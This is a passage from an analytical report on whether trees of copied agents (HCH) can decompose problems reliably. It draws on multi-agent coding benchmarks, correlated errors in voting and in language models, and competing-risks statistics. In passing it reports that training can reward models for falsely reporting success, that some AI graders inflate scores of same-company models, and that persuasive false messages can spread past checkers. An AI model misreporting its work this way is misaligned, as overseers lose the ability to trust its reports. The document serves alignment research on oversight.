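Success also fell as the number of agents grew. In a small experiment with 46 tasks, two agents succeeded 68.6 percent of the time, three 46.5 percent and four 30 percent. Some decline is unavoidable, because more features have to work. If the agents' parts never interfered and each worked or failed independently, the result for two agents would imply 57 percent for three and 47 percent for four. If instead every pair of parts had to fit, and each pair did so independently 68.6 percent of the time, three agents would succeed 32 percent of the time and four 10 percent.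 The actual results lie between these two sets of estimates, as one would expect if some pairs of features interfere and others don't.

Khatua and colleagues report in the conference version of the study that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents under the same constraints solved three. The developers managed this without being copies of one person, as the Hughs in HCH are. So competent people can handle interfaces of this size if they can talk, and the agents' poor results mostly show that these models were bad at working together. That is encouraging for strong HCH and discouraging for a trained tree. It isn't evidence about weak HCH, because siblings there can't send messages.

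### What shared notes and a lead change

The project later tested other arrangements with GPT-5.5, a newer model. CooperBench ran several of them on the same 50 pairs of features, and CooperBench (2026) added an arrangement with a task list but no lead.

| Arrangement | Pairs that passed, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Two agents, messages only | 13 |
| Two agents sharing a code repository | 28 |
| The same, with a task list | 24 |
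| One agent doing both features | 24 |
| Two agents with a lead, a task list and shared notes | 31 |
| The same, without the task list | 20 |
| The same, without the shared notes | 15 |

In the arrangements with a lead, one of the two agents is also responsible for combining their work. Shared notes made the largest difference, which supports the reply to Wentworth about shared documents. A task list was useful with a lead, but there is no sign that it helped without one.

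Fifty tasks are too few to rank arrangements that differ by three or four tasks. On nearly the full set, CooperBench (2026) found that agents with a shared repository passed 51 percent of tasks, a single agent 56 percent and a team with a lead 61 percent. Better arrangements can therefore remove most of the disadvantage of splitting the work and even turn it into a small advantage. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that the researchers expect progress to come from training models to cooperate, not from better prompts, but the results for teams with a lead suggest that how the work is organised matters too.

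The lead's role is similar to a parent's. In a typical task the other agent finished after 2 minutes 12 seconds, and the lead then spent about the same amount of time fitting the two features together. Assembly was still the weak point. In 87 percent of the team's failures the tests couldn't start, usually because the combined code was incomplete or broken. In the rest, the tests ran and found an error. When agents shared a repository but had no lead, 32 percent of pairs copied each other's changes until both had the same solution, which contained only one of the features.

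### Sixteen agents and one compiler

A much larger project shows how far a good split can go and what happens when the work can no longer be split well. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The work took almost 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could build Linux.

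The agents had no manager and no way to send messages. Each one claimed a task by creating a file in a shared folder, worked on its own copy of the code and then merged its changes. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. The work was easy to split while hundreds of independent tests were failing, because each agent could choose a different test.

Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one enormous task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini solved this with a new test program that compiled most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the randomly chosen files, so different agents could look for different bugs.

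Here the second split succeeded after the first failed, as defenders of HCH would hope. But a human watching from outside noticed the failure and invented the new split, which worked because a correct compiler, GCC, already existed. A tree working on a question that nobody can answer has no equivalent of GCC. The first split was probably also easier than most, because people have built compilers for decades and know which stages to divide them into. Simon Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who has designed several compilers, found that this one resembled a competent textbook implementation. Wentworth's claim concerns problems that nobody has split before, so the compiler is only weak evidence against it.

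Some pairs of files failed together even after each file worked when the agents tested it separately, and finding these pairs took an additional search. Random selection is much less likely to catch a faulty pair than a single faulty file. If each file has a one-in-ten chance of going through Claude's compiler, a test run includes a given faulty file one time in ten, but both files in a given faulty pair only one time in a hundred.

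## Failures that identical workers add or make worse

Many of the remedies so far end with Hugh asking a fresh copy of himself to check something. A second opinion is most useful from somebody who wouldn't have made the same mistake, and a copy of Hugh is more likely than anyone else to make it.

Suppose Hugh wrongly believes that heat pumps stop working below freezing. In an office of different people, a colleague would probably correct him. In a tree, the copy planning the school's heating rejects heat pumps, a second copy checks the plan and agrees, and so do fifty more copies that the parent asks as a precaution. This is a shared blind spot, an error that all copies make because they have the same knowledge and habits.

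We can't learn from records of human projects how serious such errors would be, because no project has employed copies of one person. The closest evidence comes from programmers who wrote the same program separately and from AI models that answered the same questions.

### Reliability amplification

A large tree needs some defence against occasional errors, because they have so many chances to occur in it. If an answer depends on a hundred subanswers and each is independently wrong one time in a thousand, the answer will be wrong 9.5 percent of the time. Engineers protect important calculations by running them three times and taking the majority answer. In 2016 Christiano proposed a version of this for agents, which he called reliability amplification.

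He considers an agent that nearly always behaves as intended but has a small probability ε of doing something actively harmful. The procedure takes three copies of the agent, lets them talk for a while and has each propose an action. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most votes.

Suppose ε is 1 percent. At least two of the three copies go wrong in 0.03 percent of cases, and Christiano accepts that nothing can be done about those. Exactly one copy goes wrong in 2.9 percent of cases. If the two good copies can't tell its proposal from their own, the bad proposal wins a third of the time, and the procedure still fails about 1 percent of the time. If they recognize the bad proposal nine times in ten, the failure rate drops to about 0.13 percent, and repeating the procedure can lower it further.

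This is harder than running a calculation three times, because three sensible people may give different sensible answers, while correct runs of a calculation all give the same number. Christiano imagines an agent that chooses at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers can't agree among themselves, the bad answer doesn't stand out, and voting can't reduce the error rate below 1 percent. The copies also need similar abilities, because one malicious superintelligence would probably out-argue two well-meaning humans. Their discussion also takes time, which is a serious problem if a node has fifteen minutes.

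The scheme also needs failures to be random. In Christiano's model, each copy fails with probability ε whatever the question is, so two copies rarely fail together. A commenter pointed out that if the agent is very likely to fail on particular questions, voting makes failure on those questions even more likely. Christiano treats such blind spots as a separate problem, security amplification, so reliability amplification doesn't deal with them.

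### Voting when copies share their errors

Suppose five copies of Hugh vote on yes-or-no questions, and each copy is wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, three or more are wrong on 5.8 percent of the questions.

Now suppose half of that 20 percent comes from a shared blind spot. On one question in ten, every copy is wrong. On the other nine, each copy has an independent one-in-nine chance of being wrong, so its overall error rate is still 20 percent. The table shows how often the majority is wrong.

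| Number of voters | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.05% |
| 51 | nearly 0% | 10.00% |

Voting removes errors that differ between copies but not errors they share, so adding more voters cannot bring the error rate below 10 percent.

The votes also become misleading. If errors are independent, a unanimous vote of five copies is wrong only about one time in a thousand. With the shared blind spot, it is wrong one time in six, so a parent who treats unanimity as near-proof will stop checking too soon.

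Most blind spots are only partial. A tempting wrong answer might fool each copy 60 percent of the time, in which case a majority of five copies would be wrong 68 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 copies about 98 percent of the time. If the answer fools each copy only 40 percent of the time, a majority of 101 copies is wrong only about 2 percent of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a large enough committee finds the truth if shared causes of error never make the voters worse than chance. Adding voters doesn't help in situations that push the whole committee below chance.

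So the share of questions on which Hugh is more likely to be wrong than right limits how much voting can help a tree. His average accuracy doesn't reveal that share. If a person is wrong 20 percent of the time because he is slightly careless about everything, voting will help him a lot. If he is wrong that often because he is completely mistaken about a fifth of his subject, it won't help at all.

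A parent might also require more than a simple majority, but a stricter threshold can't catch an error that every copy makes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. It found that the best threshold depends on how often voters wrongly vote yes, how often they wrongly vote no, and which mistake does more harm. It also found that shared errors can change the best threshold.

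Researchers often express the damage as an effective number of votes. If the errors of *n* voters have an average correlation of ρ between pairs, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. In the example with half of the errors shared, ρ is 0.44. Five copies are therefore worth 1.8 votes, and a million copies about 2.25. The formula describes how much the share of votes fluctuates and doesn't give the floor on errors, but it is convenient for comparing panels.

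### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem when they tried to make software safer with N-version programming. In this method, separate teams write the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority output. The method's reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

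Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 tests with two or more failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults involved more than one program. In one case, students had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They could do this by checking the angle at one of the points. If the points are in line, that angle is 0 degrees at either end point and 180 degrees at the middle one. More than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Shared classes didn't explain the common faults either, because all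 the ones they had analysed occurred at both universities.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also offer a less worrying explanation: testing may catch most of the mistakes that only one person makes and leave the shared ones. In either case, a voter has to deal with the mistakes that remain.

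If programs written by 27 different people failed together ten times as often as expected by chance, programs written by 27 copies of one person would presumably do so even more often. Exact copies who receive the same question in the same words, with no randomness, will all write the same program, so their 27 votes are worth no more than one. Hugh therefore has to make the copies differ, perhaps by suggesting a different method to each.

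The experiment annoyed supporters of N-version programming. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some of these supporters had described it inaccurately. They had claimed only that voting may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. A recent repeat of the experiment with AI supports this more moderate claim.

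In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to coding agents running 23 different models and had each one write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests, and 27 of those programs made no mistake in a million further tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the further tests, whereas about 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently.

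Most of the faulty programs had trouble with the same geometry problem, which was checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle, that is much larger than the smallest circle containing the triangle.

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible team of three from the 48 programs and took each team's majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a team, and 68 percent of the teams never failed. The worst program had failed 10,469 times, but no team failed more than 419 times. This is good evidence that voting helps even when errors are correlated.

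The average for the other 32 percent of teams works out at about 416 failures, almost the maximum. So voting removed the errors that only the worst program made, but when most of a team's programs had the common fault, nearly all of that fault's effects remained. This result resembles the right-hand column of the table above.

Using different coding tools reduced identical failures surprisingly little. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65 percent of those written with the same tool failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 55 percent of those written with different tools. Ron and colleagues generated only one program for each combination of tool, model and language, so they didn't measure how closely two attempts by the same model would agree.

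### How alike the mistakes of AI models are

Larger comparisons also show that different models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas random choices would have agreed 33 percent of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

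More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. This is possibly because good models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are concentrated on questions with one very tempting wrong answer. If so, a more capable Hugh would make fewer mistakes, but voting would remove a smaller share of them.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Together the models were worth 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single model 71.8 percent, while independent voters with the same error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed should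 almost always be right.

Over three sets of questions, Kohli's panels of models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 votes, while panels of human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8. This suggests that people's errors are less alike than models' errors, so replacing a mixed human staff with copies of one worker would lose more diversity than replacing a mixed panel of models. But the "correct" answer to each question was the one most of 100 people chose, so some of the models' shared errors may be readings that many people would also find reasonable.

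A majority vote can even do worse than the best single voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually agreed with each other.

Some pairs of models are much less alike than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared several pairs on difficult science questions, counting only cases in which at least one model was wrong. In its four examples, both models gave the same wrong answer in 2 to 47 percent of those cases. Someone assembling a mixed panel can use such figures to choose its members, but an HCH tree has only copies of Hugh to choose from.

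### Asking one model several times

These comparisons involve different models, which correspond to a mixed staff. The closest match to a tree of copies is one model answering the same question repeatedly.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models vote on behalf of individual voters and ran each model five times. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 percent of voters, and Llama did so for 84 to 90 percent. Using five runs instead of one made no detectable difference to the error for the group the models represented worst. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tested models on legal documents, found that taking the majority answer from three identical requests changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Varying the form of the request raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points in a sample of 30 cases, but a larger sample didn't confirm a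 benefit.

Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, seems to find the opposite for difficult competition mathematics. All 19 estimates of the correlation between a model's repeated attempts at a problem are negative, which would mean that the attempts share even fewer errors than chance predicts. This would be very good news for voting, but the result comes from the formula used. The formula estimates a model's accuracy on one problem from N attempts, then uses the same attempts to estimate the correlation. Some algebra shows that it always gives

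−1 / (N − 1),

however many of the attempts were right. Three attempts always give −0.5 and eight always give −0.143, and the published estimates are exactly these values. The calculation also has to leave out any problem that every attempt got wrong, which is where a blind spot would appear.

The competition scores are more useful. One model made eight attempts at each of 50 problems, and its majority answers scored 39.3 on average. Nitarach tried to vary the attempts by telling the model to begin with small cases in some, work backwards in others and identify the type of problem first in others. An even mix of four approaches scored 38, and two milder mixes scored 40. Scores normally varied by about 1.7 between identical runs, so none of these differences means much.

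Hugh could give fifty copies fifty different hints, but this result suggests he shouldn't expect too much from them. Three of the four approaches scored lower than the original when all eight attempts used the same approach, so an unusual hint may add diversity while making each answer worse.

Recognising the right answer once somebody has found it would help more. According to figures from the competition's organisers, the same model solved about 45.5 problems at least once in 20 attempts. Some of the difference from 39.3 comes from having more attempts, but Nitarach also attributes part of it to correct answers that were outvoted by a more common wrong answer. A copy of Hugh who can verify a proof doesn't need to know how many other copies believe it. Verification helps much less with policy questions, where an argument can look sound to every copy and still be wrong.

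The people who set up a tree can also look for Hugh's blind spots before copying him. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers search for ways all their components might fail together and change the design accordingly, rather than leaving diversity to chance. Similarly, somebody could give Hugh several hundred questions with known answers, find the mistakes he makes reliably, and warn him about them. This would catch the heat pump mistake, but not one that nobody has discovered yet.

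Another option is to stop using identical workers. One participant in the debate about HCH suggested that Hugh could be a team instead of a person, and that different levels of the tree could use different people. This would restore some of the protection of a mixed staff, but it would also bring back different vocabularies and perhaps different aims.

### Messages that spread because they persuade

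Wentworth also warns that a node far down the tree could ignore its question and instead reply, with an argument, that the person at the top urgently needs to know X. If the argument is compelling enough, the node's parent would pass it on, and so would the parent above that.

The messages that reach the top of a large tree can be misleading even if every node is honest. The tree produces an enormous number of messages, and at each level somebody decides which ones to pass up. Messages may survive these decisions because they are true, but they may also survive because they are alarming, flattering or easy to follow. People's reflex of leaving out evidence against their own answers makes this worse, since an answer without visible weaknesses is more likely to be passed up.

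A simple calculation shows how strong this selection could be. Suppose ten children answer the same question, and their parent passes on the answer it finds most convincing. The parent's parent then chooses among ten such answers, and so on up the tree. Suppose also that one in a thousand answers at the bottom is false but so convincing that it always wins unless a parent discovers that it is false. The table shows how often the selected answer is one of these false answers.

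| Selections so far | No checking | Each parent catches 80% | Each parent catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 63% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 1.6% | 0.006% |

A parent who chooses among ten answers has ten chances to receive a false one, so false answers spread if parents catch fewer than 90 percent of them and die out if parents catch more.

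The last column is based on the assumption that every parent has an independent chance of noticing the problem. This is roughly true if the parents are different people, since a story that fools one manager may seem like nonsense to the next. But in a tree of copies, an argument that has fooled one Hugh is likely to fool the next. Suppose Hugh can see through 95 percent of the irresistible answers and the remaining 5 percent fool every copy. After four selections, the chance of a false answer is 39 percent instead of 0.006 percent. Persuasive errors are therefore partly a result of shared blind spots, and identical parents make them considerably worse.

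This calculation exaggerates the danger for an ordinary split, in which each child gets a different subquestion. The children's answers don't compete, and if Hugh asked for the price of a boiler, he can ignore a warning about the fate of mankind. The calculation applies better when a parent asks many copies the same question and picks the best reply. Defenders of HCH recommend this when a parent doesn't trust an answer or doesn't know how to split a question. The advice to let children report anything that seems important might prevent lost context, but it also makes it easy for Wentworth's messages to pass up the tree.

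He doesn't think the danger is fatal. He expects that copies of himself would watch for such messages and probably wouldn't be crippled by them, though he isn't confident, and he is much more pessimistic about the vast majority of other people. Another participant suggested that HCH is especially vulnerable because it has so little contact with experiments, and asked whether a tree of people with access to a laboratory would do better. Wentworth agreed that being able to run experiments would make him much more optimistic, but he didn't consider it essential, because what people already know about the world contains far more evidence than any experiment has produced.

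Experiments help because their results don't depend on how persuasive a message is. If a node claims that a new battery will last ten years, a parent can have somebody test the battery instead of relying on the node's argument. But Hugh usually has to choose which claims to test, and he is unlikely to spend money testing one that all his copies find obvious.

Shah thought selection of this kind could become a major problem for trees, but he didn't know of strong real-world evidence that it alone makes teams of agents not worth having. Wentworth believes, from impression rather than measurement, that it already does significant harm to our civilisation.

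AI models that grade other models provide some evidence about a single step of selection. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each of several companies as a grader and counted an answer as correct if it matched the grader's own. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because some of those models' mistakes matched their own. They also underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong. Some graders especially inflated the scores of models from their own company.

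A parent who judges answers by whether he would have given them himself will do the same, passing on errors he shares and rejecting some answers that are better than his own. But the graders saw only answers to multiple-choice questions, with no arguments that might persuade them. So the study shows that similar minds excuse each other's mistakes, which is one part of Wentworth's argument, but not that persuasive errors accumulate over many levels.

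### Teams with no careers or budgets to defend

Teams built from a single AI model also allow a rough test of how this report sorts causes of failure. An AI agent has no promotion to win or department to protect. If conflicts over such things caused nearly all project failures, a team of identical agents should work smoothly. If coordination problems also cause failures, the team should still have trouble with context and interfaces.

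Pairs of agents running the same model passed far fewer programming tasks than one agent doing both halves, even though the pairs could exchange messages. Some recursive language models also got worse when they were allowed more levels of helpers. Both results can be explained without rivalry, so they support keeping lost context and mismatched interfaces on the list of causes that carry over to trees, though they can't show what share of human failures those causes explain.

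These teams can still have some bad incentives, because training can reward a model for falsely reporting success. Copies of a person wouldn't necessarily have that habit.

These teams are limited evidence about copies of a person, partly because their results depend heavily on their instructions and working arrangements. In the follow-up tests with pairs of coding agents, adding a lead, a task list and shared notes more than doubled the number of tasks passed. So when a team fails under one set of instructions, the instructions may be the cause, and Hugh could have practised with better ones before anyone copied him.

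Weak models are another problem, since a worker who can't do the task alone will also fail when working with copies of itself. In Nitarach's tests, a larger model scored 39.3 out of 50 with eight attempts per problem, while a smaller one scored 31. No change to the instructions improved the score nearly as much. Giving the smaller model 32 attempts lowered its score to 26, because each attempt had less time. A bounded tree must also choose between more copies and more time per copy, and choosing a capable Hugh probably helps more than collecting many votes from a poor one.

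Training may also make copies of a model more alike than copies of a person would be. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and others (2024), who found that the code a language model writes varies less than the code in its training data. Making the model's output more random didn't solve this, and the problem was worse in models trained further with human feedback. A person given a different starting point might move further from his first idea than such a model does.

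That makes it risky to apply the figures for repeated runs to Hugh. His copies may agree less often than Claude's five nearly identical votes suggest. They would almost certainly fail together more often than the 27 students did, because the students were different people.

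## What corrected base rates predict for amplification

Copies of Hugh would avoid some causes of project failure but not others, so a decomposition tree should fail less often than the project record suggests. If 8.5 percent of big projects finish on budget and on time, a corrected base rate estimates how many would have done so without the causes that copying removes. Demographers have a method for this kind of question, which they use to estimate, for example, how long people would live if nobody died of heart disease.

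### Removing one cause of death

Suppose that of 100 people aged 70, 36 live to 90, 32 die of heart disease before then, and 32 die of other causes. In a world without heart disease, fewer than 68 (36 + 32) would reach 90, because some of the 32 people saved would die of something else first.

The usual calculation multiplies the chances of surviving each cause of death. If heart disease and one other cause are independent and equally deadly, and 36 percent of people survive both to age 90, then 60 percent survive each one, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Without heart disease, 60 percent would reach 90.

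The general formula starts from the rate at which each cause kills people who are still alive. Adding up these rates over all causes and all the years in question gives the total risk *R*, and the share of people who survive is *S* = e^(−*R*). If the removed causes carry a share *r* of the total risk, the remaining risk is (1 − *r*)*R*, and the share of survivors becomes

S^(1 − r).

In the example, *r* is one-half, and the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. Statisticians call this subject competing risks, and *On the Mathematics of Competing Risks* (Birnbaum, 1979) reviews its origins and methods.

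The same formula works for projects if *S* is the success rate. A project that survives a dishonest bid can still fail because two of its parts don't fit, just as someone who survives heart disease can die of cancer. The table applies the formula to several base rates. For the last one, the Department of Defense's *Updates to Selected Analyses from the Performance of the Defense Acquisition System* counts 61 of 202 major weapons programmes that breached a Nunn-McCurdy cost threshold between 1997 and 2017, so 70 percent did not.

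| What counts as success | Rate in the record | Corrected, r = 0.5 | Corrected, r = 0.8 | r needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On budget, on time and with the expected benefits | 0.5% | 7% | 35% | 0.87 |
| On budget and on time | 8.5% | 29% | 61% | 0.72 |
| On budget | 48% | 69% | 86% | 0.06 |
| No Nunn-McCurdy breach | 70% | 84% | 93% | – |

The values of *r* in this table are assumptions, because nobody has measured what share of the risk to human projects comes from causes that would disappear among copies. The starting rate matters at least as much. With *r* at one-half, the corrected rate can be 7 percent or 84 percent, depending on the starting rate. The last row is slightly too optimistic because it includes young programmes that have had little time to go wrong.

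Breakdowns of cost growth don't supply *r* either. The Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System, 2013* (2013) examined every contract action on six space programmes and attributed 34 percent of the cost growth to contractors' execution (mostly design flaws and rework), 25 percent to changes in the work, 23 percent to integration and 18 percent to developing technology. Changes to the systems' key performance requirements contributed nothing. These categories don't show which problems came from conflicting interests. Shares of cost growth also differ from shares of risk, because one expensive programme can dominate the total.

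### One record, three different answers

The formula also assumes that the causes occur independently. Suppose 100 projects have the same record as the people above. Thirty-six succeed, and investigators blame each failure on whichever cause occurred first, which is A in 32 cases and B in the other 32. The number that would have succeeded without A depends on how many projects had both causes.

| How the causes are spread | Only A | Only B | Both | Failures blamed on A | Successes without A |
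|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same project | 32 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 68 |
| Independent | 24 | 24 | 16 | 32 | 60 |
| Always in the same project | 0 | 0 | 64 | 32 | 36 |

The investigators' record is identical in all three rows. In the last row, A and B always occur together and either is enough to cause failure, so removing A prevents no failures. In that case, if A is rivalry between contractors and B is a badly understood interface, a tree free of rivalry would do no better than the contractors.

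More data of the same kind wouldn't settle which row is true. Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved this for deaths. His proof assumes that everyone has a potential age at death for each cause, and that we observe only the earliest age and its cause. Whatever pattern of ages and causes we observe, some set of independent causes would produce it exactly. The good fit of a model with independent causes is therefore no evidence that the causes are independent.

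The usual calculation can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. In one of Tsiatis's numerical examples, two causes together leave fewer than 1 percent of individuals alive at age 10, in arbitrary units of time. Without the second cause, 37 percent would be alive, but the usual calculation gives 14 percent even with perfect data. This estimate is too low because individuals who are vulnerable to one cause tend to resist the other.

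In projects the opposite seems more likely. Three-quarters of the failed software projects in Cerpa and Verner's survey had both of the two most common factors. The Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System* (2016) gives three root causes for the breach of OCX, the ground control system for GPS satellites. Officials feared a gap in satellite coverage, so they rushed the contract and accepted engineering shortcuts. The government and the contractor both underestimated the cost of meeting the security requirements. They also both performed poorly, and the government lacked people who understood software. Removing the schedule pressure would have helped, but it wouldn't have given either side a better understanding of the security requirements.

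American law provides a rough test of removing causes one at a time. According to Bliss, if the Pentagon keeps a programme after a critical breach, it must restructure the programme to address the root cause. The Remote Minehunting System survived a breach in 2009 on these terms. The Pentagon cancelled it in March 2016, after building 10 of the 54 planned vehicles, because the vehicles were still too unreliable. The Department of Defense blamed obsolete technology, ageing test vehicles and the complexity of the system. This is only one programme, and the restructuring may never have fixed the original problem, but the outcome is what one would expect if several causes were each enough to make the programme fail.

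More data about each project could in principle solve this problem. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which Tsiatis's result no longer holds once we know characteristics of the individuals that affect their risks. For projects, a useful characteristic might be the number of rival firms involved, if that changes the risk from conflicting interests more than the risk from a difficult design. This approach requires further assumptions about how the characteristics affect the risks, and far more projects than PARCA's twenty or so.

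### The least and the most that removal could save

Without assuming independence, we can limit how many failed projects removing causes would save. The minimum is the number whose recorded causes are all removable, and the maximum is the number with at least one removable cause. The following invented table shows the six failures among ten projects.

| Invented project | Removable causes | Causes that stay | Saved at least? | Saved at most? |
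|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Dishonest bid | – | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital | Change of sponsor, rival departments | – | Yes | Yes |
| Tunnel | Dishonest bid | Parts that don't fit | No | Yes |
| Tax database | Rival departments | Requirement lost on the way | No | Yes |
| Satellite | – | False assumption | No | No |
| Ferry | – | False assumption, parts that don't fit | No | No |

Removing these causes would save between two and four projects, raising the success rate from 40 percent to between 60 and 80 percent. The rate would be 60 percent if the misfit would have ruined the tunnel by itself, and 80 percent if the tunnel failed only because a contractor who had bid too low couldn't afford to fix the misfit. Both figures depend on a complete record, and even 60 percent may be too high if the bridge also had a flaw that nobody recorded.

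We can do this calculation roughly for the Pentagon's failures using only the totals for each cause. Bliss's tally doesn't break down the ten cases of poor management by cause, but the Department of Defense did in a 2016 table of 21 analyses. Nine of the ten cases involved faulty systems engineering and eight involved contracts with inadequate incentives, so at least seven involved both. A copy of Hugh needs no contract but can still make the engineering mistakes, so removing the contract problem might have saved all eight programmes or none of them.

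The four programmes with quantity changes are easier to judge, because Bliss counted a quantity change as a root cause only if the other cost growth would not have caused a breach on its own. Removing quantity changes would therefore prevent a breach in all four. Removing both kinds of cause would prevent one in between 4 and 12 of the 21 programmes. If all six unrealistic estimates were lies as well, the upper limit would rise to 18.

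Applying these limits to the 42 of 202 programmes that had a critical breach between 1997 and 2017 would lower the critical breach rate from 21 percent to between 17 and 3 percent, probably nearer 17. The rate would fall to 3 percent only if every unrealistic estimate had been a lie and every engineering fault had been harmless on its own. Bliss, however, blamed most of the unrealistic estimates on false assumptions.

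### Adjusting for what counts as failure

Some breaches have causes that don't apply to a tree. The Joint Standoff Weapon, a glide bomb, had a critical breach in 2014 because better weapons had become available and the Navy stopped buying it at 3,185 units instead of the planned 7,000. Nothing comparable can happen to a tree that produces one answer. The Advanced Arresting Gear, which stops aircraft as they land on a carrier, breached because its development cost rose from $301 million to $961 million. The Department of Defense attributed 85.5 percent of the growth to failures in full-scale tests, which forced engineers to redesign most of the hardware. But similar design errors could occur in a tree, and there might be no full-scale test to expose them.

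For ideal HCH, only defective results count as failures. Flyvbjerg and Gardner's published figures are consistent with anywhere from 0.5 to 92 percent of big projects having delivered their benefits. With *r* at one-half, the corrected success rate is between 7 and 96 percent, and even this range counts a project that drew fewer passengers than forecast as a wrong answer. We can therefore infer almost nothing about ideal HCH from the well-known 0.5 percent figure.

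### Adjusting for copies and for size

Copying also adds failures that no project record contains, mainly the errors that all copies share. Let *c* be the chance that such an error ruins an answer that would otherwise have been right. The success rate is then the corrected rate multiplied by 1 − *c*. If *c* is 20 percent, the 61 percent in the table above becomes 49 percent. Shared errors would cancel the whole gain from 8.5 to 29 percent if *c* were about 71 percent. That seems too high for ordinary questions, but not for ones on which Hugh is badly mistaken.

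Size can do more damage. If an answer depends on 100 parts that must all be right, and each is right 99 percent of the time independently of the others, all of them are right only 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 1,000 such parts the chance is about 0.004 percent. Big human projects have many parts too, so their failure rates already include some of this. But suppose a tree has *k* times as many critical parts as the project it is compared with, and the risk grows in proportion. Its success rate is then

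S^(k(1 − r)) × (1 − c).

If copying removes 80 percent of the risk (*r* = 0.8) but the tree has five times as many parts that must be right (*k* = 5), then *k*(1 − *r*) = 1 and the advantage disappears, even before counting shared errors.

Parents can check parts and repeat them. The next table gives the chance that all 100 parts end up right. In the right-hand column, half of each part's 1 percent error rate comes from mistakes that every copy would make on that part. A checker in the table catches 90 percent of the errors he doesn't share and none of the errors he does share, and he corrects every error he catches.

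| Precaution for each part | All errors independent | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% |
| One check by another copy | 90% | 58% |
| Majority of three copies | 97% | 60% |
| Majority of any number of copies | nearly 100% | at most 61% |

A single competent check provides most of the benefit of repetition, but getting above 61 percent requires a check that doesn't depend on Hugh's judgment.

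Correlation between errors in different parts has the opposite effect. If one misconception would spoil all 100 parts, and Hugh has it 1 percent of the time, all the parts are right 99 percent of the time. Each part still fails 1 percent of the time, but the failures coincide. Shared errors therefore help when many parts must all succeed, although they hurt when a second copy is supposed to catch them. This makes the 37 percent figure a reasonable warning about the risk of large trees, but a poor estimate of any particular tree's chance of success.

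Engineers face the same difficulty with machines that stop as soon as one component fails. Bedford and Lindqvist (2004), in *The Identifiability Problem for Repairable Systems Subject to Competing Risks*, note that if such a machine is as good as new after each repair, a record of when it failed and which component was responsible isn't enough to work out each component's reliability. Engineers also need an untestable assumption, such as that the components fail independently.

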